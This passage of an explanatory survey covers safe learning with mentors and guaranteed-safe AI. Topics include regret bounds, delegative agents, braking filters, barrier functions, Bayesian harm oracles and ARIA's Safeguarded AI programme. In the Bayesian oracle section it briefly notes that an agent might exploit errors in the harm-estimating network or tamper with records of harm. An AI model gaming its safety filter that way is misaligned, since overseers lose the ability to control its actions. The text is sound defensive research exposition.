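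The learner never observes payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only what the mentor would do. Since its behaviour doesn't depend on the payoffs, the guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions.

The most important assumption is *local generalization*, which means that what is safe in one case is nearly safe in similar ones. For some number L, and any two inputs x and x′,

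|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Suppose the mentor has decided how to treat a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray, and the next patient has a 3.1-millimetre spot. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, copying the earlier decision adds at most one percentage point to the risk. The assumption can fail if the danger rises abruptly at 3 millimetres. It might still hold if distance depended on more than size, so that these two spots counted as very different. The learner doesn't need the value of L, but it needs to measure how far a new case is from earlier ones.

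Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any action that differs from the mentor's could be fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe* proves that a learner cannot do this in general without constantly asking the mentor questions, even for classes of policies that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

Local generalization alone doesn't guarantee that a learner can survive while rarely asking questions. By the paper's negative theorem, if the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question approaches zero, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1. This means the learner almost certainly wouldn't survive where the mentor certainly would. The result holds even if the inputs are i.i.d. and the learner knows them all in advance.

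The proof spreads the danger thinly over many separate regions. Suppose a million inputs are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, L is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. Divide the range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other action's risk rises from zero at the section's edges to 0.005% in the middle, and averages 0.0025%. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so the learner can't use an answer about one section to infer anything about the others.

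At least 9,000 sections contain no question. The learner has to guess in those sections, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 inputs. The risks from these wrong guesses add up to about 11, so the learner's chance of survival is about e^(−11), or 0.001%.

### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar cases

This construction needs mentor policies that become more complicated as T grows. *Avoiding Catastrophe* gives a positive result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable online. Either the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or it must have finite VC dimension and the inputs must be smoothed.

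The algorithm runs a version of exponential weights on a finite list of policies that approximates the class. In a fixed share of rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor and updates the weights from the answers. In the other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and finds the nearest earlier input for which the mentor recommended the same action as that policy. If that input is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor instead of acting.

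Exponential weights limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how much risk each one adds. Over a million rounds with inputs described by a single number, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each adds about 0.01% to the risk, for a total of about 1%.

With n numbers per input, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again up to logarithms. For a million rounds, with all constants set to 1, this gives:

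| Numbers describing each input | Added chance of catastrophe | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 6% | 250,000 |
| 5 | 28% | 530,000 |
| 20 | 71% | 850,000 |

The result matters more in theory than in practice. With 20 numbers per input, reducing the added risk to 1% would take about 10⁸² rounds. The computation is also impractical because the list could contain about 10⁵⁴ policies for a Littlestone dimension of 10 and a million rounds.

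### Environments with lasting consequences

The catastrophe model compares the learner and the mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't count the harm of ending up in a worse situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, no resets, and states from which the learner may never return. It compares the learner's total reward with the total the mentor would earn acting separately from the same starting point. If the mentor chooses the good door and the learner the fatal one, the comparison includes the reward the learner loses in every later round.

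The proof turns an ordinary online learning algorithm into one for these environments in three steps:

1. An algorithm that needs feedback in every round can instead ask for it at random. If it asks in k of T rounds on average, its regret bound for k rounds is multiplied by T/k.
2. Adding the distance check turns this into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.
3. The same algorithm then earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If r bounds its regret in the catastrophe model, measured by the sum of payoffs, it loses at most (T + 1)r in total reward.

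The last step applies local generalization to the environment's transitions. When the learner copies the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the next state change by at most L times the distance. If these changes add up to 1%, the states the learner visits have nearly the same distribution as the mentor's. Over a million rounds, the difference can reduce total reward by at most 10,000 units, even if some states are traps.

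Both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds and n is how many numbers describe a state. For a million rounds, this expression is about 32,000 when n is 1 and 720,000 when n is 20. The learner must also observe the full state and know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded mentor decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions.

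### Pessimistic agents

Other methods decide when to ask by assigning probabilities to many possible models of the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that collects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

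To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. It calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both models were correct. If this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

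The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as a power grid failing. For any event that a computer could recognise within certain limits on time and memory, the agent's chance of ever being the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β)/(c · w)

Here w is the initial probability of the true model. The proof constructs a second model that matches the true one until the event happens and gives zero reward afterwards, and c is this model's initial probability divided by w. Both models make the same predictions until the event happens, so observations before then cannot change their relative probability. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the second model, and any policy that would cause the event has a worst-case reward of zero.

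A major advantage is that nobody has to define the event or know in advance that it is bad. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, limiting the risk to 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a while first can make w much larger. The theorem also applies to harmless new events, so an agent this cautious might avoid useful actions because nobody has tried them.

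In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking. Cohen and Hutter don't bound how long this takes, and the full method is generally too hard to compute. Cohen and colleagues give a similar long-run result for Mentee, another agent, which leaves exploration to a mentor and asks more often when it expects to learn more.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose the best long-term action with at least some small probability in every state. In the two-door example, the agent can find the safe door by watching the advisor choose once.

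The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the advisor. It also discards hypotheses that become too improbable, because even a very unlikely one could otherwise make it delegate forever.

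Kosoy proves explicit bounds for an agent that discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, and so looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. The bound on regret, which is measured from 0 to 1, shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the bound on the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent looks ahead a million rounds, these factors are about 0.03 and 32. The bounds also grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who chooses the best action at least 10% of the time, the regret bound at this horizon is above 2, even with the remaining constants set to favourable values. This is vacuous, since regret cannot exceed 1. The regret bound compares the agent with the best possible policy, not with the mentor, so a mediocre but safe advisor can be enough.

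These methods require the true model to be among those the agent considers. If it isn't, every remaining hypothesis may wrongly predict that a fatal action is safe, and Kosoy's agent won't delegate. Cohen and Hutter's agent can consider all computable models, but then no practical computer could run it. *Avoiding Catastrophe* doesn't need a list of possible worlds, but it assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class, and this assumption could fail in a similar way.

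### Safety with probability 1

The online post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that even a well-designed agent can't be certain to remain safe throughout its lifetime. If an agent correctly learns human values from what it observes, some sequence of observations would presumably still convince it that everyone would be better off dead. There is a nonzero chance that cosmic rays would flip bits in its memory and produce that sequence. Over a long enough time, the frequency of flipped bits would settle at a very low rate that a competent agent could allow for. On this argument, the agent should be safe eventually, but not with probability 1 from the start.

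Several replies object to the word "only" in the title. One points out that delegative reinforcement learning has guarantees for finite times. Another suggests a bound on the chance that the agent is still far from optimal at time T, at least in sufficiently simple environments. A third questions whether the required bit flips would happen before the end of the universe, and notes that an agent with more data would probably need more false evidence to change its mind. The post's author clarified that they meant only that the chance of harm isn't zero.

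In that form, the argument is right but rules out very little. Almost every statistical guarantee allows a failure probability δ above zero, and a δ of one in a trillion would satisfy most people. In the replies, two commenters disagree about a more important question, whether an agent can usually recover from its mistakes. One thinks it usually can't in the real world. The other thinks most reasonable-seeming actions have no very important irreversible consequences, so a guarantee could hold approximately. Neither gives evidence, and the answer probably differs greatly between screening payments and operating a power grid.

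### Safety limits without a mentor

*Constrained reinforcement learning* maximises reward while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. According to Plaut and colleagues' *Avoiding Catastrophe*, the two most relevant results, from 2021 and 2024, show that a learner can stay within limits it doesn't know at first. But they assume that the learner starts with a policy known to be safely below the limit, observes the harm it causes and is periodically reset. The paper adds that other methods require the learner to know from the start exactly which actions cause catastrophe.

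A known safe policy lets the learner explore a little. Suppose the policy causes harm in 1% of episodes and the limit is 2%. Even if a new policy always caused harm, the learner could use it in a random 1% of episodes and stay just below the limit. This is reasonable if the harm is a dented robot that can be repaired before the next episode, but not if the harm is permanent and fatal, because with a 2% risk per episode the total risk soon becomes large.

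The approaches need different kinds of knowledge:

| Approach | Source of safety information | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about unfamiliar cases | Mentor's actions | Similar cases have similar safe actions |
| Pessimistic agent | Mentor's actions and a prior over models | The true model is in the prior |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Safe advisor | One of finitely many hypotheses is true |
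| Constrained reinforcement learning | Known safe policy and observed harm | Usually, regular resets |

### Depending on the mentor

Under a guarantee relative to a mentor, even a learner with zero regret is as likely to cause a catastrophe as the mentor is. *Avoiding Catastrophe* recommends against using such a system unless there is a mentor who is almost always safe.

Asking a mentor to choose an action can be safer than having the mentor watch the system and intervene when something looks wrong. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise that someone else's actions will lead to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions.

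The mentor must also respond in time. In all these models, the mentor supplies an action in the same round that the system asks for help. A bank can approximate this by holding a suspicious payment until somebody reviews it. But a car travelling at 108 kilometres per hour covers 60 metres if its driver takes two seconds to respond. Such a system needs a safe action to take while it waits, and in these models only the mentor provides one. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available. They suggest that future systems might learn from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person becomes more careful after food poisoning.

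The learner also has to recognise when it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a simple video game. The researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent usually ran past the coin and kept going right, because going right had always earned the reward. A second agent, trained on the new levels, acted as the mentor and chose the next move whenever the first agent asked for help.

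The researchers tested each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels. Some methods had the agent ask when it was uncertain which move to make. These improved its performance, but it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin. Other methods had it ask when an anomaly detector found unfamiliar game images, or unfamiliar patterns in the agent's internal representation of them. These did somewhat better, but no method that could be used without training on the new levels did better than asking at random just as often.

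Trinh and colleagues trained two further systems on the new levels to decide when to ask for help, and both did far better than asking at random. One received the game images and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible, but never when it wasn't. The other received only the original agent's internal representation. It asked less often when the coin was visible than when it wasn't, and learned instead to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

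The researchers concluded that the original agent's representation probably didn't include the coin. The distance check could fail in that case, because a level with the coin in the wrong place would look familiar. This was one experiment in a simple game, with a mentor that always answered immediately.

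## Proofs of safety relative to a model of the world

A learner that asks a mentor depends on the mentor to know what is safe. If engineers understand an environment well enough to describe it mathematically, they can instead try to prove in advance that a system will stay safe there. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this family of methods *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts:

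- The *world model* describes mathematically how the environment responds to the system's actions.
- The *safety specification* defines which outcomes in that model are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

A certificate against altered inputs covers only a network's output, such as the label it gives a payment. A proof that uses a world model can also cover what happens afterwards, such as whether a car hits something.

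### A filter that can overrule the driver

A learned driver is steering a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The driver is a large neural network that nobody can verify, so engineers place a simple filter between it and the controls. They assume that the brakes can slow the car by at least 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v at a deceleration of a takes v²/(2a) metres, which is 40 metres here. If the obstacle is d metres away, the car's safety margin is

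h = d − v²/(2a)

The filter passes on each of the driver's commands only if h would still be at least zero at the next check. Otherwise, it brakes fully.

The proof is by induction. The car starts with a margin of at least zero, and the filter allows only commands that keep the margin at or above zero. Full braking never reduces the margin, because each metre the car travels shortens the distance to the obstacle and the remaining stopping distance equally. So the car always stops in time, whatever the driver does. The world model is the equation for braking, and the specification is that d never falls below zero.

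If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², the car needs 67 metres to stop. The theorem is true in its model but doesn't apply to this road. A filter that starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle will let the car hit it at about 45 km/h. The model also has to include the sensors. If they can overestimate the distance by up to 5 metres, the filter must subtract 5 metres from every reading. If they miss the obstacle, the filter won't brake at all.

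### Shields and barrier functions

A *shield* applies the same idea to a model with a finite number of states and actions. A program lists every state that isn't already a failure, then repeatedly deletes any state in which every action might lead to a failure or a deleted state, until no such states are left. In each remaining state, at least one action is sure to lead to a remaining state, and the shield lets the learned system choose only among such actions. For example, the program would delete the state of travelling at 20 m/s 30 metres from the obstacle, because a crash is already unavoidable. When outcomes are random, a probabilistic shield blocks actions that make failure too likely.

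The number of states grows quickly. If six quantities describe the situation and each has 100 possible values, there are a trillion states.

A *control barrier function* avoids listing states. It is a quantity, such as the margin h, that is at least zero in safe states, and the filter limits how fast it can fall. A common rule is that h may shrink by at most a fixed fraction of its current value per second, so it can approach zero but never cross it. For the car, with that rate set to 1 per second, the rule allows an acceleration of at most a(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s, this gives:

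| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | Accelerating by up to 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | Holding the speed, but not accelerating |
| 50 m | 10 m | Braking by at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | Only full braking |

The filter chooses the permitted acceleration closest to the one the driver asked for, so it intervenes gradually.

Finding a barrier function is easy for this car but can be very hard for a power grid. One approach is to train a neural network to act as the function and then verify that it meets the conditions. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, points out that checking such a certificate can take far less work than finding it.

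### Allowing for errors in the model

Engineers who don't know the road's condition can require the proof to hold for a set of models. If the deceleration could be anything from 3 to 5 m/s², the filter has to start braking at 67 metres. On a dry road, that is 27 metres earlier than necessary. If the set also includes ice that allows only 1 m/s², the distance becomes 200 metres.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing what they might do, without giving probabilities, because an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour may be impossible. The proof then has to cover every possibility. For example, a pedestrian walking 2 metres from the car's path might step towards it at 2 m/s, reaching it in one second. A car travelling at 20 m/s and 20 to 40 metres away can neither stop in time nor get past first. The filter would have to slow the car to about 36 km/h near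 every such pedestrian, which is slow but possible. On a crowded street, where people stand much closer to the traffic, the same requirement could bring the car almost to a halt.

Another way to allow for errors in the model is to lower the probability of safety that the proof guarantees. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues put the chance of staying safe at no less than (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the filter makes ten checks a second and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed chance of safety is 96.5% for an hour of driving, but only 0.002% for 300 hours. The true chance may be much higher, since most errors in the model won't cause a crash, but the proof doesn't establish that.

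Learning the world model from data doesn't remove these difficulties. Zou (2026) notes in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model may learn that poor visibility often accompanies collisions without representing what would happen if visibility suddenly got worse. Such a model can predict well in ordinary conditions and still be a poor basis for a safety proof.

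### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

A filter could also use data to decide which models of the world are plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a filter that starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and a prior probability for each, then updates the probabilities as data arrive. The filter blocks a proposed action if any hypothesis that is still plausible gives it too high a probability of causing harm. This is the same kind of pessimism that Cohen and Hutter's agent uses, but the filter only vets actions that another system proposes.

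Suppose the car is 70 metres from the obstacle, and the driver wants to hold its speed for another half-second:

| Road | Prior probability | Probability after the data | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 80% | 97% | 0.1% |
| Wet | 10% | 2.9% | 90% |
| Icy | 10% | 0.1% | 99% |

The chance of a crash, averaged over the three hypotheses, is 2.8%. A filter that used this average and allowed risks of up to 5% would let the car continue. But if the road is wet, the car will probably crash.

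The first result assumes i.i.d. data. The filter multiplies each hypothesis's current probability by its chance of harm and picks the hypothesis with the largest product. Here that is the wet road, so the filter uses a risk of 90%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the risk chosen this way eventually stays at or above the true risk. With enough data, the true hypothesis becomes and remains the most probable one, so another hypothesis can have a larger product only if its chance of harm is higher. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes. A driver's data also aren't i.i.d., because its actions affect what it sees next.

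The second result allows data that depend on the past in any way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. The proof uses the argument that limited the gambler's winnings in sequential monitoring, applied to one divided by the true hypothesis's probability. The filter can therefore work as follows:

1. Rank the hypotheses from most to least probable.
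2. Keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. Use the highest chance of harm among the hypotheses it has kept.

If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ this figure is never below the true risk for any proposed action. In the example, the lowest prior is 10%, so at δ = 5%, α must be below 0.5%. Setting α to 0.4% keeps the dry-road and wet-road hypotheses and drops the icy-road one, which again gives a risk of 90%. A simpler bound in the same paper divides the largest product by δ times the true prior. In the example, that bound would be more than 500%, which is vacuous for a probability.

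Both results require the true hypothesis to be on the list with a prior above zero. If there is oil on the road and no hypothesis allows for it, the filter has no guarantee. The list must also be countable. If the deceleration could be any number from 1 to 5 and the prior were spread smoothly over that range, each exact value would have a prior of zero. Long lists make the filter more cautious. With a million equally likely hypotheses and δ = 5%, α must be below one in 20 million, and a single far-fetched hypothesis that the data haven't ruled out can block a harmless action.

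Bengio and colleagues tested the filters in a small simulation. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, without knowing which of 1,024 possible settings determined the rewards. A reward above a certain limit caused an explosion, which ended the episode. With a small α, the second filter blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it seldom intervened and explosions were common. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a filter that averaged over the hypotheses. For a guarantee at δ = 5%, α would have to be below about 0.005%.

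The filter also has to learn what counts as harm. One hypothesis might define harm as an injury, and another as an injury that somebody records. The two make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the records, so earlier data can't distinguish them. If α is small enough, the filter will probably keep both and can block the first attempt at tampering, provided the correct hypothesis treats tampering as harmful.

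For a realistic system, nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate them, but acknowledge that the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. The theorems don't cover those errors, which is probably the largest obstacle to using the theorems in practice.

### What engineers have verified so far

The best-known large proofs concern ordinary software, whose world model can be quite small because it has to describe only what each instruction does and which inputs are possible. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, reports the effort behind two famous examples. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At the same rate, a million lines would take 2,900 person-years. CompCert, a verified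 compiler, took about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years. HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, used such methods to protect vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and a team of experts tried and failed to hack the verified components.

AI is making proofs easier to produce. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which language models had to write programs together with proofs that they were correct. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. A small, separate program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the language model. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so it did not test whether models can write them.

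Proofs about learned controllers cover much smaller systems. Even for the ACAS Xu networks, which have 13,000 parameters, the proofs in the verification competitions cover only the networks' advice, not whether the two planes avoid a collision.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA funds research on these methods through a £59 million programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The original plan was to build a *gatekeeper*, a process that lets an AI system act only after a proof that the system meets a safety specification, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

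ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In late 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for writing models and checking proofs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that rapid progress in frontier AI had made it less useful to develop specialised systems to work with those tools. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces that there will be no second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. The first-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion.

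ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists 22 funded projects on theory. One concerns certificates for systems with random behaviour, and another is led by Vanessa Kosoy, who designed the delegating agent described earlier. The programme's main application is now cybersecurity. In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for three to six teams to build verified software and one team to attack it. They will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for review. ARIA accepts further applications from builders on a rolling basis and hasn't yet announced the successful teams.

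This change moves the programme to the area where world models are easiest to write, so the programme will do less to test the more ambitious claims. The change isn't evidence that modelling physical systems failed, since ARIA gives other reasons for it.

### Does the world model only move the problem?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates claim too much. He argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify, and that proofs are irrelevant to the real system if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact.

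Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that they plan to verify what a large network proposes, or a simpler system that can overrule it, rather than the network itself. The braking filter shows that this is possible, so the objection doesn't apply to that design.

Hatfield-Dodds's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a proof relative to a world model hasn't solved the problem but only "moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer engineers to spend the time studying specific threats directly. Other critics point to the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the program was free of certain errors, but this couldn't guarantee that the landing would succeed or that a circuit wouldn't fail.

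The defenders make three replies. First, a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a proof can assume that the brakes slow the car by at least 3 m/s² without predicting the exact deceleration. Second, the proof may need to cover only a short time. The braking filter predicts only whether the brakes can still stop the car after the next command. Third, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup controller when they disagree.

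The first two replies work well for the car. The third depends on how early the warning comes. If the monitor detects the wet road only when the car brakes at 40 metres, no backup controller can stop the car in time. A light test of the brakes at 100 metres would help, but somebody would have to anticipate the problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because an inspector can question the figure of 5 m/s². They add that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to carry out dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous plan needs to work only once, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, and people have to be able to check it.

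### People, biology and physical machines

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that would verify that the risk of harm from each DNA sequence somebody wants to make is below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds says a similar proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since much of what human DNA and RNA do is still unknown. Other critics say that predicting a new virus's effects would mean simulating a whole body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

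The defenders reply that it could be enough for a program to check the narrower question of whether any protein from the virus can bind to a protein on the surface of human cells and help the virus get in. If none can, the virus can't infect people. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which the defenders accept for the sake of caution. They admit that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. Even if it worked, it wouldn't cover a toxin or a virus that destroys crops. A much more modest specification, that a machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, is already realistic. Engineers could prove it because it is a property of software, but the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

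Human conversation is harder still, because whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context. Defenders of the approach largely agree with the critics here, and say it is unsuitable for chatbots. Critics find this frustrating, because defenders cite the dangers of general-purpose AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary, but cite narrow, well-understood systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible. This criticism is fair, because verifying even a thousand power grids would limit the damage a dangerous AI system could do without making the system itself safe.

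The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Critics expect it to speed up proofs but not the modelling, which has already taken experts decades. Defenders expect AI assistants to draft models and find cases that people have overlooked. The benchmark results support the critics' view of proofs but don't test their view of modelling. Ammann says that as proofs become easier, trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check carefully.

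A buyer also needs to know that the proof applies to the actual machine they are buying. Defenders suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, while critics think continuous physical inspection would be needed. Ammann lists this check among the problems that still need work.

### Where each side is right

The case for proofs is strongest for software, because its designers decide what it should do and can describe almost everything that affects it. Even for software, a proof covers only part of the danger. ARIA estimates that attacks on code that don't involve phishing, tampering with suppliers or similar methods account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime.

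The case for these proofs is also strong for machines in controlled surroundings, such as a train on a closed track or a robot behind a fence. Engineers can enforce many of the model's assumptions by measuring the brakes, limiting the speed and keeping people out. Power grids and supply chains are plausible candidates too, since the combined behaviour of thousands of customers is easier to bound than that of one person. But the model would have to account for events such as a strike or a panic, which can make those customers all act at once.

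Both sides are partly right about cars on public roads. A filter can guarantee that a car stops before a stationary obstacle if the brakes and sensors work as the model assumes, but not that the car will never be in a crash, because another driver can hit it after it has stopped. The critics have the better argument about new viruses, persuasion and an AI system with open-ended access to the internet, because nobody yet has a world model that covers what matters in those cases and is still precise enough to permit useful actions.
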